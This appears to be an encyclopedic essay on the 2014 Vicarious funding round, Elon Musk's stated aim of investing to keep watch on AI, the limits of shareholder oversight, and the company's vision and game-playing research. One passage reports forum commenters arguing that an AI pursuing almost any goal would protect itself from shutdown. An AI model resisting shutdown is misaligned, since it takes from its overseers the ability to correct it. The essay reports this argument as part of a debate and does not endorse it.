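# The 2014 investment in Vicarious by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Ashton Kutcher

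## The company and the $40 million round

Vicarious was an artificial intelligence company in the San Francisco Bay Area that aimed to write software able to think and learn like a person. In March 2014 it raised $40 million from investors including Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's co-founder and chief executive, and the actor Ashton Kutcher. Three months later Musk said he had invested to keep an eye on a technology he thought dangerous, not to make money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought the Vicarious business in 2022 for its robotics company, Intrinsic.

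How much an investor can learn about a company through a stake like Musk's depends on the stake's size, the rights that came with it and who else invested. Some of these details are public, but many are not.

### The founders and their plan

D. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded Vicarious in 2010. While finishing a doctorate at Stanford, George had co-founded Numenta with Jeff Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky of the handheld-computer maker Palm. Numenta builds software based on a theory of how the brain works. Phoenix had run Frogmetrics, a touchscreen analytics company, and then worked as entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of Peter Thiel, an early Facebook investor. Good Ventures (2012) included both biographies in the announcement of its investment in Vicarious. The company's legal name was Vicarious FPC Inc., where FPC stands for flexible purpose corporation,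 a California company form that lets directors pursue a stated purpose besides profit.

Phoenix called the human brain "a truly general-purpose learning architecture" (Synced, 2017), and the founders proposed to copy its neocortex, the part that handles sight, movement, language and mathematics. Phoenix told the Wall Street Journal that if you translate the neocortex into code, "you have a computer that thinks like a person". Lifeboat Foundation's *Zuckerberg, Musk Invest in Artificial-Intelligence Company* reproduces the opening of that story. The usual name for such a machine is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, as opposed to a system built for one task, such as playing chess or sorting photographs.

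George described the company's plan in a February 2011 television interview, transcribed in Bloomberg's *Scott Brown & Dileep George, Co-Founders, Vicarious Systems* (2011). (Scott Brown appears to be Phoenix under an earlier surname, since the company has only ever named two founders.) The first step was software that recognises objects in photographs and video and could, for example, judge from a slide whether a tumour is cancerous. Next, the software would act on its surroundings and learn cause and effect. Everything that people call high-level intelligence would then build on that knowledge. George expected the work to transform robotics in about ten years and to yield "real human-like intelligence within about 15 years", or by about 2026.

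Three years after the interview, Vicarious was still working on the first step. *Attempting to Code the Human Brain* (Rusli, 2014) described a team of eight with no product and quoted Phoenix as saying, "We don't have the perception problem solved." The company thought it might need more engineers and another five to ten years.

### How a startup sells shares

A company with nothing to sell depends on money from investors. It raises this money in rounds, each time issuing new shares and selling them at an agreed price. Seed or launch money pays for the first hires. The Series A and Series B are the first and second large rounds, and later rounds continue through the alphabet. In each round one investor, the lead, negotiates the price and terms with the founders and usually invests the most. The other investors then decide whether to join on those terms.

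The price per share implies a value for the whole company, called its valuation. An investor's stake is the amount invested divided by the valuation, including the new money. For example, if a $40 million round hypothetically left a company worth $200 million, the new investors would together own 20 percent of it, and one who supplied $1 million would own 0.5 percent. If the company were worth $400 million, both stakes would be half as large. The terms of the investment also determine matters such as who sits on the board and which shareholders get information rights, which entitle them by contract to reports on the company's finances and progress.

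### Early money from the Facebook circle

Founders Fund invested first. Synced dates Thiel's seed investment to late 2010, and by the time Vicarious announced itself in February 2011, its backers included the venture firm Felicis, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Facebook chief technology officer Adam D'Angelo and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir. Bloomberg's presenter also named Sean Parker, another early Facebook backer. Brown would tell her only that they had invested less than $10 million. He said an AI company did not need much money because its main cost was researchers. He agreed that software able to understand pictures would be valuable to Facebook, then the world's largest photo-sharing site, but doubted that this was why investors with ties to Facebook had backed Vicarious. He attributed their investment to a passion for technology that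 might change things on a large scale.

Founders Fund had also backed DeepMind, a London startup with a similar ambition. Phoenix told Rusli that the two companies briefly discussed merging in 2010 but stayed separate.

The Series A followed on 21 August 2012 and raised $15 million. Good Ventures led the round. Moskovitz had founded this for-profit investment firm on the understanding that all its earnings would go to a charitable foundation. Founders Fund invested again, alongside Open Field Capital and two existing angel investors (people or small firms that back startups very early), Steve Brown and Zarco Investment Group. Moskovitz joined the board. He had already taken part in the launch round, which Founders Fund had led, according to The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others* (2012).

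In the announcement, Cari Tuna, the foundation's president and Moskovitz's fiancée, gave a reason for investing that had little to do with returns: "It's essential that the right people bring this technology into the world." So well before Musk invested, some shareholders thought it mattered who owned a company like this.

### March 2014

The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the Series B on 21 March 2014. The $40 million round exceeded all the company's previous funding combined. Zuckerberg invested personally and not through Facebook, as a Facebook spokesman told the Journal. Adweek's *Mark Zuckerberg Lives Vicarious-ly With Investment In AI Company* noted that the spokesman gave no sign that the social network would use the software. Kutcher invested through his fund, A-Grade Investments, according to The Register's *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm*.

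There is no such detail for Musk. The Washington Times (2014) noted that he and Kutcher declined to comment. In Entrepreneur's *The Robots Are Coming*, Phoenix would not confirm that Musk was involved. Musk confirmed it himself in June.

Other investors joined Musk, Zuckerberg and Kutcher. In a press item on its website, Vicarious (2020) listed Lonsdale's venture firm Formation 8, Zuckerberg, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Thiel. Synced adds Sam Altman of the startup incubator Y Combinator. The venture firm DCVC also dates its first investment in Vicarious to 2014 but doesn't specify the round.

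The timing helps to explain why so many investors joined the round. Google had bought DeepMind in late January, for more than $500 million according to Rusli's sources, though most reports in March gave $400 million. Facebook had reportedly been interested in DeepMind too. In December 2013 it had hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and one of the best-known researchers in the field, to run a new AI laboratory, and Zuckerberg talked about AI at length on its January earnings call. After DeepMind's sale, few companies openly trying to build a thinking machine were left for investors to choose from. Zuckerberg put his own money into Vicarious even though LeCun had publicly dismissed as hype its 2013 claim to have beaten CAPTCHA, the distorted-text test that websites use to tell people from programs.

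Phoenix gave him and the others a long-range pitch. He told investors that human beings were doing "a lot of things that computers should be able to do." In time, the software would find cures for diseases, create cheap renewable energy and do most of the jobs that people do. In the near term, it would learn to recognise textures as well as objects. Business Insider India's *Elon Musk And Mark Zuckerberg Have Invested $40 Million* (2014) gives the example of a user asking for a chair made of ice and the computer knowing what to show. Phoenix said there would be no profit any time soon. The month before, Rusli had quoted him calling artificial intelligence "the last invention you'll ever have to invent."

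Investors could not easily inspect Vicarious. The company kept its full address secret for fear of hackers. Aydin Senkut, the head of Felicis Ventures and already a shareholder, had never seen the laboratory when Rusli wrote about the company that February.

Neither the company nor its backers ever published how much each person paid, the valuation or the terms of the shares. Without the amounts and the valuation, each investor's stake can't be calculated. Musk may have owned several percent of Vicarious or a tenth of one percent, and he may or may not have had a right to regular reports.

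### Who led the round

Accounts also differ on who negotiated those terms. On the day of the announcement, VentureBeat named Formation 8 as the lead. VCPost's *Mark Zuckerberg and Ashton Kutcher invest $40M in stealthy AI startup Vicarious* (2014) did too, but it drew on VentureBeat and so isn't independent evidence. Phoenix confirmed to Entrepreneur that Formation 8 had taken part but didn't describe its role. The firm is also listed first on Vicarious's website.

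The evidence that Musk was also a lead investor is a sentence in the same Entrepreneur article, which mentions "several news reports" without identifying them. The evidence for Zuckerberg comes mainly from databases. StartupIntros' *Series B funding round for Vicarious raising $40M in March 2014*, for example, lists him as the lead, above more than twenty venture firms, and gives no source. That is a lot of firms for a round of this size, and the list may well include backers from other years.

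The confusion over who led the round could have started with press coverage that credited all the money to the best-known investors. The headline in Business Insider India credited the entire $40 million to Musk and Zuckerberg. Nine months later, *In development* (Mangalindan, 2015) attributed the company's whole $70 million to Silicon Valley luminaries "like Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk".

The evidence better supports Formation 8 as the lead investor. A reporter named it on the day, and the company listed it first. Venture firms also routinely lead rounds, and it would be unusual for one to be led by a private individual who would not admit to having invested. This isn't proof, because no one from Vicarious or Formation 8 is on record as saying that the firm led. If it did, Musk would have joined on terms that someone else had worked out. If it also put in the largest share, as leads usually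 do, no other investor can have supplied more than $20 million. With at least half a dozen others in the round, Musk's share was probably much smaller than that.

### The rest of 2014, and a sum that does not quite close

In April four more founders of technology companies invested in the Series B: Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Marc Benioff of Salesforce, Jerry Yang of Yahoo and Janus Friis of Skype. Vicarious (2020) called their investment "an additional shot of capital" and did not give the amount.

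Then, on 6 November, the Swiss engineering group ABB announced an investment through its venture arm. ABB had more than 250,000 industrial robots in use worldwide and was the first investor with an obvious use for the product. It presented the deal as support for long-term research on vision, language and motor control for robots (ABB, 2014). The round came to $12 million. *ABB invests in AI startup Vicarious* (Tobe, 2014) described ABB as the only investor, but Girish Nadkarni, who ran the venture arm and was in a position to know, said that ABB had put in less than $10 million and that others had joined (Shepard, 2014, *ABB VC Unit Invests in Vicarious Artificial Intelligence*). Global Venturing (2014) called the round a Series C, while some databases list it as an extension of the Series B.

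Three of these rounds have published sizes, $15 million, $40 million and $12 million, which add up to $67 million. Tobe, citing the startup database Crunchbase, gave a total of $72 million, which leaves roughly $5 million for the launch funding and the April addition together. The $5 million is inferred from press reports, and Vicarious never confirmed it. Other totals from the same year would give different amounts.

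| Date of report | Total raised to date | Rounds of published size by then | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | about $16 million (Rusli) | $15 million | about $1 million |
| March 2014 | $60 million (VentureBeat) | $55 million | $5 million |
| November 2014 | nearly $70 million (ABB) | $67 million | under $3 million |
| November 2014 | $72 million (Tobe) | $67 million | $5 million |

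VentureBeat's figure already included the extra $5 million before Bezos and the other April investors came in. This suggests that the $5 million was launch money, which fits Brown's "less than $10 million", and that the $72 million total includes nothing for April. The *Vicarious* entry in the startup database at startups.one.gob.es also lists rounds of $5 million, $15 million, $40 million and $12 million, and gives no amount for any other funding in 2014.

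Later totals have the same gap. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported $122 million after a new $50 million round, which again implies $72 million before it. Yet Phoenix said in *Samsung, Wipro Follow Jeff Bezos in Funding AI Startup Vicarious* that Samsung and Wipro had each put in "millions" in the meantime. Such totals seem to leave out amounts that investors did not disclose. Rusli's lower figure is harder to reconcile with these totals, unless it covers only the backers the article names later, Founders Fund and the early Facebook employees. If the higher count is right, Vicarious had raised somewhat more than $72 million by the end of 2014, but the public record does not show how much more.

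## Investing in order to watch: Musk's stated reason

Musk explained his investment in Vicarious on 17 June 2014, three months after the round, in an interview on the business channel CNBC. The channel had just ranked SpaceX first on its annual list of fifty disruptive companies. Julia Boorstin, a presenter, remarked that Musk invested almost nothing in companies other than his own. He agreed and said his only publicly traded shares were in Tesla and SolarCity, the solar power company he chaired. Boorstin then asked him what Vicarious was.

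Musk replied that he had also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. TheBlaze's *Why Billionaire Elon Musk Is Worried About Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes him as saying he wasn't "actually trying to make any investment return". He liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on" because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome. Kelly Evans, another presenter, interrupted to ask what was dangerous about it, and Musk mentioned films such as *The Terminator*, in which a military computer network turns on humanity. When Evans asked which dangers he could actually do something about, he said, "I don't know."

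Boorstin asked again why Musk had invested and what Vicarious did. Musk said the company called its method recursive cortical networks and was essentially emulating the human brain. When she suggested that he wanted the technology to serve good ends, he agreed, then returned to the film, saying its characters hadn't expected their AI to turn out as it did. "Nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition," he added, quoting Monty Python. He said he didn't know what people would use AI for either, but there were "some scary outcomes". Evans proposed Mars as an escape. In Weiss's (2014) version, in *Elon Musk*, Musk replied, "The AI will chase us there pretty quickly." Consumerist's *Elon Musk Cites 'Terminator' As A Reason To "Keep An Eye On" Artificial Intelligence* treated the whole exchange as comedy and concluded that Musk had no idea how to stop such a thing.

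That may be unfair to him. The presenters twice cut him off as he was starting to say what people needed to do. By October he had at least part of an answer. He told an audience of MIT students that AI probably needed regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level". The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose advisory board Musk had joined some months earlier, reported the speech and recalled his explanation for the Vicarious investment.

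Musk said "mostly" when he gave his reason, so he may have had others. But he also gave the same reason in an undated video whose subtitles appear in Amara's *Artificial Intelligence is scary. Elon Musk explains why*. Asked why he had invested in DeepMind and Vicarious, he said he wanted to see how AI was developing. He also described the danger more precisely than he did on CNBC, saying that a computer will do exactly what its goal requires, so a badly chosen goal could be disastrous even if nobody intended harm.

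### The earlier stake in DeepMind

Musk had first tried this approach two years earlier. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, traces it to a conversation with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. The two met at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis visited the SpaceX factory. There, Musk explained that going to Mars might preserve human consciousness if a world war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation struck Earth. Hassabis added AI to the list of threats, because machines might surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Musk said nothing for almost a minute. He soon invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor it.

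Musk told Vanity Fair in 2017 that his DeepMind stake "gave me more visibility into the rate at which things were improving", and he thought that rate was far faster than people realised. Scarola's *Elon Musk Invested in an A.I. Company Just to Keep Tabs* and AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017) both include the remark. In the longer quotation in AI Business, he said people missed the progress because they didn't see robots walking around. Neither article explains what Musk had seen at DeepMind, or whether he had learned it from company reports, visits or conversations with Hassabis.

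The stake gave him no say over who would own DeepMind. A few weeks after the canteen conversation, he had described the company to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and an old friend. The two men came to disagree sharply about AI, as Page thought that machines surpassing people would simply be the next stage of evolution. At the end of 2013 Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal, and spent an hour in an upstairs closet at a Los Angeles party talking to Hassabis on Skype, but they failed. Page then agreed to a safety council with Musk as a member, but according to Isaacson it met only once, at SpaceX, and Musk decided that it was worthless.

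Musk bought into Vicarious within about two months of Google's purchase of DeepMind, which ended his position as a DeepMind shareholder. He had learned from that deal how little a minority shareholder can prevent. The timing makes his stated reason more believable and suggests that he didn't expect the new stake to give him much power.

### What a small shareholder can see and stop

Owning shares in a private company doesn't by itself tell an investor much about it. California law lets shareholders inspect a company's accounts and the minutes of its meetings, but only for a purpose reasonably related to their interests as shareholders. That condition could be hard to meet for someone who says he isn't interested in the return. In 1971 the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to let Charles Pillsbury see Honeywell's shareholder list and its records on weapons. He had bought shares because he objected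 to the fragmentation bombs the company was making for the Vietnam War, and the court ruled against him because he was concerned with the company's policy, not the value of his investment. California courts don't have to follow that ruling, and Musk never tested whether they would.

Most venture investors rely on a contract instead. Information rights usually entitle them to regular financial statements and a budget, and sometimes to visit the company and question its managers. Startups often reserve these rights for investors above a certain size, and the usual terms let the company withhold trade secrets. At an AI company, these include most of what a worried investor would want to know. Someone with full information rights could learn when Vicarious would run out of money without learning what its software could do.

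Founders can tell an investor much more than the contract requires, and they have good reason to talk to Elon Musk, who could offer them advice, publicity and introductions. But an investor can't enforce this kind of access. Even Aydin Senkut, an early backer, hadn't seen the Vicarious laboratory by early 2014.

Shares usually carry votes as well. The preferred shares that venture investors buy often come with a veto over a sale of the company or over new shares with better terms. The holders normally decide by majority whether to use it, so an investor with one percent can't block anything alone. These vetoes tend to protect the investors' money. Shareholders don't vote on which experiments the researchers run or how carefully they test a program.

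A seat on the board comes closest to real oversight. Directors can examine the company's records, question the chief executive and approve budgets. A majority of them can replace the chief executive, but a single director has only one vote. Directors also owe a duty to the company and its shareholders, and must ordinarily keep what they learn confidential. A director who saw something alarming could argue or vote against it, or resign, but couldn't simply take the research to a newspaper or a competitor.

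Dustin Moskovitz had held a seat on Vicarious's board since 2012, but no source shows that Musk had a seat or any special rights. Musk's answers on CNBC don't settle how much he knew, either. He revealed nothing new, since Vicarious had already used the name "recursive cortical network" publicly when it announced its CAPTCHA result in 2013. But an investor with confidential information would be unlikely to disclose it on television.

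Good Ventures and Musk also had different reasons for investing. Good Ventures wanted the "right people", as Cari Tuna put it, to bring the technology into the world, which fits with leading a round and taking a board seat. Musk claimed only that he wanted to watch, and a small stake and a friendly founder might be enough for that.

### A company with a purpose besides profit

Vicarious's legal form, the flexible purpose corporation, could have mattered to a shareholder worried about safety. California created the form in a law that took effect in January 2012, and renamed it the social purpose corporation three years later. Vicarious was founded in 2010, so it must have adopted the form afterward.

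Directors of an ordinary company who sacrifice profit for another goal risk complaints from shareholders that they have neglected their duty. A flexible purpose corporation must name at least one special purpose in its articles, the founding document it files with the state. The purpose can be charitable, or it can be to limit the harm the company does to its workers, the community or the environment. Directors may then weigh this purpose against profit. The law also provides for reports to shareholders on how the company is pursuing the purpose, and requires a two-thirds vote to change it.

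How much this would have helped Musk depends on the purpose stated in the articles. If they mentioned the safe development of AI, the directors could have delayed a risky product with less fear of a lawsuit, and a shareholder who asked about safety would have had a much better claim to an answer than Pillsbury had. If they mentioned something else, such as scientific education, the form would have helped him little. Neither Vicarious's funding announcements nor the press coverage of its rounds quoted the purpose. Even if it did cover safety, the form would have allowed the directors to put safety ahead of profit but not required them to.

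### Whether the money does harm

The drawback of investing in a company to keep an eye on it is that the money funds the technology that worries the investor. Musk's interview set off an argument about this on LessWrong, a forum whose members often write about the risks of AI. One commenter objected that DeepMind was doing ordinary AI research, not safety engineering, and that if Musk was paying for the development of unsafe AI, his interest in safety made no difference.

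Another commenter wasn't sure how investing would help someone keep an eye on AI, but wondered whether DeepMind and Vicarious gave their investors information that they withheld from others. Someone else welcomed the public attention, saying that Musk had moved the conversation from whether AI was dangerous to which organisation was best placed to prevent the danger, and that he might now read a serious report on that question if he received one. Several people complained that the *Terminator* example would make sensible listeners dismiss the subject as science fiction. Others defended it, saying that the film's machines attack people because people try to shut them down, which is close to a serious argument that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have reason to protect itself.

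The objection about money is right in principle, but how much it matters depends on what would have happened without Musk. Vicarious had plenty of willing investors in March 2014, and if he had declined, the company could probably have sold his shares to someone else. In that case his money sped up the research very little. His name may have mattered more, because the publicity it brought could help a small company hire people and raise more money. His fame would also have made the founders more willing to talk to him, so his access and the help he gave the company probably grew together.

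Members of the forum had discussed a similar puzzle in 2012, when they asked why Peter Thiel was funding both Vicarious and the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that warned about the dangers of advanced AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One commenter suggested that owning a share of an AI company gives an investor leverage over it. This idea is more ambitious than Musk's and suits Thiel's position better, because his firm had invested at the start, when Vicarious had few other sources of money. Someone who joins later, with a small part of a round with many investors, can threaten the founders with little except refusing to invest again.

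### From watching to building

In 2015 Musk went beyond watching and gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on AI safety. The New York Times (2018) mentions both this gift and his help that year in creating OpenAI, an independent laboratory that would build superintelligence with safeguards. The LessWrong objection doesn't apply to grants for safety research, since they don't finance an AI developer, but it does apply to OpenAI, which was a developer from the start and received about $38 million from Musk over several years.

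According to Isaacson, Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI to counter Google's dominance, and reasoned that many competing systems would be safer than a few under corporate control. But Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*, describes Hassabis's anger at Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, who had listened to DeepMind's plans at the safety meeting at SpaceX and then "used what they had heard to double-cross him". Musk attended that meeting as a member of Page's council, not as a shareholder, but any kind of watching carries the same risk. Someone who learns how fast a laboratory is moving may respond by starting another one, and a founder who expects this has good reason to show investors less.

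Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after a dispute over control, and in 2023 he started xAI, a for-profit competitor. The next year he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, for abandoning the nonprofit mission. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, he testified about his motives, saying that he had worried about AI for a very long time and that it "could kill us all". Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026) reported that he also told the court he didn't want "a Terminator outcome", the same example he had used twelve years earlier. He thought the people building artificial general intelligence should not need to produce financial returns. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* notes that he later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company.

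OpenAI's lawyers didn't dispute that AI was dangerous. William Savitt, who led the defence, suggested during hours of cross-examination that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in charge. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman testified that Musk had wanted a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death. The defence also argued that Musk's donations were unconditional, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. If that is right, his $38 million gave him fewer formal rights over OpenAI than an ordinary shareholder has over a company.

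This testimony bears only indirectly on Vicarious. The defence's theory doesn't explain that investment well, because a small part of a $40 million round couldn't have given Musk control and there is no sign that he sought it. The theory better fits his attempts to keep Page from getting control of DeepMind, before he invested in Vicarious, and to take control of OpenAI later. Someone who hoped to control the technology eventually would also have wanted to know how quickly it was advancing, so Musk could have been honest with CNBC and still have wanted control.

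The trial didn't decide between these accounts. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026), and the jury didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The jury also didn't rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited his claim by trying to hire away its employees for a rival AI business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, said they would appeal.

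## What Vicarious built with the money

The "recursive cortical networks" that Musk mentioned on CNBC were the company's method for teaching a computer to see. They recognise objects by working out which shapes and surfaces could have produced an image. Vicarious announced in October 2013, before Musk invested, that the software could solve CAPTCHAs, but it didn't publish the details until October 2017, in the journal Science. Earlier in 2017 it had published Schema Networks, a program that learned cause and effect from a video game. The first two steps of George's 2011 plan were sight and then cause and effect.

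### How a Recursive Cortical Network reads an image

By 2017 most image recognition relied on deep learning, in which a neural network passes an image through many layers of simple calculations. Designers train the network on thousands or millions of labelled pictures, adjusting the calculations until its answers match the labels. Such networks start with few assumptions about what objects look like, whereas George's team built in many, mostly from research on the parts of the brain that handle sight.

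RCN is a generative model, meaning it describes how an image comes about. It can draw a letter, or take an image and find the letters most likely to have produced it. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli, 2020) explains the reasons for the design, and *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

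The model treats surfaces and outlines separately. It represents a surface as a grid of small patches, each with a colour or texture. Neighbouring patches normally look alike, but they can differ sharply where an outline runs between them. Because an object's shape doesn't depend on what fills it, the model can recognise a familiar shape in an unfamiliar material. The company's 2014 pitch used the example of a chair made of ice, which George was still using in 2020.

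Outlines consist of parts arranged in a hierarchy. Short line segments combine into corners and curves, which combine into whole objects. In the 2025 paper's illustration, a square has four corners, each made of four line segments. Objects share parts, so a corner learned from one letter can be reused in another.

Each part belongs to a pool of versions that differ slightly in position, size or angle. The model picks one version from each pool, so it can still recognise a letter when a stroke has moved a little. Without lateral connections between neighbouring pools, every stroke could move independently, and the pieces of an A could drift apart and still count as an A. These connections record which versions fit together, so when one segment shifts, the next has to shift with it and the outline stays continuous.

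To read an image *x*, the program searches for the combination of objects and parts, *z*, that best explains the whole image. This is the *z* with the highest probability given *x*, written P(*z* | *x*). By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to P(*x* | *z*) × P(*z*), so a good combination has to fit the image and also be plausible in itself.

There are far too many possible lists to check them all, so RCN uses a shortcut called belief propagation, in which neighbouring parts of the network repeatedly exchange numbers that represent how likely each part is to be present. A forward pass carries evidence up from line segments to letters. A backward pass starts from the most likely letters and compares the segments they should produce with the image. This method isn't guaranteed to find the best answer when connections form loops, as they do in RCN, but George's team found that it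 worked well if the parts exchanged their numbers in a suitable order.

A small example, adapted from the 2025 paper, shows how one possible explanation can reduce support for another. Suppose an image contains three marks. Part *a* would produce the first two marks, part *c* the last two, and part *b* all three. After the forward pass, all three parts have support. Suppose also that each part has a 10 percent chance of appearing in any image. The chance of *b* appearing alone is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, and the chance of *a* and *c* appearing without *b* is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. Both possibilities fit the marks perfectly, but *b* alone is nine times as likely, so support for *a* and *c* falls, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

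The same process can separate letters in a CAPTCHA. In WGBH's *AI Model Fundamentally Cracks CAPTCHAs, Scientists Say* (2017), George used the example of an A overlapping a B. Suppose the B hides part of the A's right leg. The forward pass finds strokes that support both letters, and perhaps some false candidates made from pieces of each, much as a "u" next to an "n" can look like an "m". The backward pass assigns the upright and curves of the B to that letter, so those strokes no longer support anything else. On a blank background, the gap in the A's leg would be evidence against an A. But the B covers that spot, so the program treats the missing piece as unknown rather than absent and keeps the A as a candidate.

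The program produces the answer "AB" and a record of which strokes belong to which letter. It doesn't have to separate the letters first, which CAPTCHA designers had made difficult by crowding them together.

### The 2013 announcement

Vicarious (2013) announced success rates of "up to 90%" on CAPTCHAs from Google, Yahoo, PayPal and others. Phoenix contrasted the software with deep neural networks, which he said relied on "brute force", meaning huge computing power and datasets. The company released a video but no paper, and said it didn't plan to release the algorithms. The CAPTCHA demonstration was the only public one of its technology when Musk and the others invested five months later.

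The 90 percent figure was the average accuracy per character, according to the company's chart, reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA 'Turing test'* (2013). But a website lets a visitor in only if every character is right. If a program reads each character correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it solves a CAPTCHA of *n* characters with probability *pⁿ*. With 90 percent accuracy and eight characters, that is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, so the program would fail more than half the time. Some of the press missed the difference. Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI* reported that the software could crack a CAPTCHA 90 percent of the time.

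Even a 43 percent success rate would easily defeat a CAPTCHA. Stanford researchers had proposed calling a scheme broken once a program solved 1 percent of its puzzles, since a program can keep trying. Solving 1 percent of eight-character puzzles takes only about 56 percent accuracy per character. A program could break CAPTCHAs while reading much worse than a person, so breaking them was weak evidence of human-like vision.

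Luis von Ahn, who co-invented the CAPTCHA, had already received as many as fifty claims to have beaten it. He told Forbes it was hard to be impressed because he saw such claims every few months. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford AI researcher who had taught George, told Scientific American the result was probably a good advance but that he would need to know more. Yann LeCun pointed out that other groups with impressive brain-inspired vision systems had published results on standard tests, so anyone could compare them. Popular Science's *CAPTCHA is Dead, But the AI Winter Lives On* called the demonstration "clearly a stunt".

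George answered that publishing led researchers to work towards the next paper and think only a year ahead, while Vicarious wanted to make longer bets. Phoenix added that the company didn't want to give spammers ideas. That was a reasonable case for keeping the CAPTCHA solver private for a while, but it didn't answer LeCun's criticism, because Vicarious could have reported scores on ordinary photographs without helping spammers.

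Dustin Moskovitz, a board member, was far more enthusiastic, saying in the press release that Vicarious was "at the forefront of building the first truly intelligent machines." A director is unlikely to express doubts in a press release, but his comment at least shows that outsiders couldn't rely on well-informed investors for a sober account of the company's progress.

### The 2017 paper

The *Science* paper gave critics much of what they had asked for. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) summarises its results, which this time covered whole CAPTCHAs. A single model solved 66.6 percent of puzzles from Google's reCAPTCHA, 64.4 percent from BotDetect, 57.4 percent from Yahoo and 57.1 percent from PayPal. A model tuned to one style could reach 90 percent. If the puzzles had eight characters and errors were independent, the reCAPTCHA result would imply about 95 percent accuracy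 per character. The general model still fell well short of people, who solved 87.4 percent of the reCAPTCHA puzzles, according to Inside Science's *Robots Break Popular 'I Am Not a Robot' Tests* (2017).

More remarkably, the model needed little training. Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do* reported that it learned from five examples of each character for reCAPTCHA. These were clean, undistorted letters. By the paper's estimate, a leading deep network would need about 50,000 times as much training data, drawn from actual CAPTCHAs.

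Given enough data, though, deep networks could score very well. Google researchers had reported by 2014 that one of theirs read the hardest category of reCAPTCHA with 99.8 percent accuracy. Vicarious argued that such networks were brittle, and tested this by varying the gaps between letters in CAPTCHAs. Small changes sharply reduced the accuracy of a deep network trained on CAPTCHAs, while RCN's held up. Vicarious designed this comparison itself and chose a change that its own model was built to handle. The result does show that a high score on familiar puzzles needn't carry over to slightly different ones, but a network trained on more varied spacing might have done better.

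RCN also beat deep networks at reading text in photographs while using 300 times less training data, according to the abstract of George's *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*. Vicarious put a reference version of the code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, so anyone could see how RCN worked.

### Learning the rules of Breakout

In Breakout, a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained a program on this game, then changed the layout without letting it practise again (*Schema Networks*, 2017). They wanted to know whether a program could adapt to a new layout at once, as a person who understands how the ball and paddle work can.

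The program learns short rules, or schemas, about what causes what. A rule might be that pressing left moves the paddle left, or that a reward follows when the ball hits a brick of a certain colour. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold (a logical AND), but an event can follow from any one of several rules (a logical OR).

The program learns the rules by minimising its prediction errors plus a penalty for complexity, which favours a few simple rules. Finding the best possible set would take too long, so it adds rules one at a time, accepting only those that make no false predictions on the training data. To play, it finds the earliest reward that seems reachable and works backwards through the rules to the moves that would produce it.

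The team compared its system with A3C, one of the best deep-learning methods for video games at the time. A3C learns which moves tend to earn points without building an explicit model of the game. The team tested it with the screen image alone and with added information about objects. The table gives average scores on five altered games, using whichever version of A3C did better.

| Change to the game | Schema Networks | A3C |
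|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 41.4 | 11.1 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 35.2 | 9.6 |
| Bricks that reappear in random places | 21.4 | 6.9 |
| Three balls to keep in play, no bricks | −0.1 | −17.5 |
| Rewarding and penalising bricks on opposite sides | 5.8 | 1.6 |

For the first four games, A3C had trained on 200,000 frames of the standard game, twice as many as Schema Networks had seen of a smaller version. Kansky and colleagues averaged only the best two of A3C's five training attempts but all five of their own, so that choice didn't put A3C at a disadvantage. Moving the paddle by a few pixels was enough to ruin A3C's play. The team designed the game in the last row to test whether the programs had learned what caused the rewards. That result is weaker because the gap of about four points was smaller than the typical variation in either program's scores.

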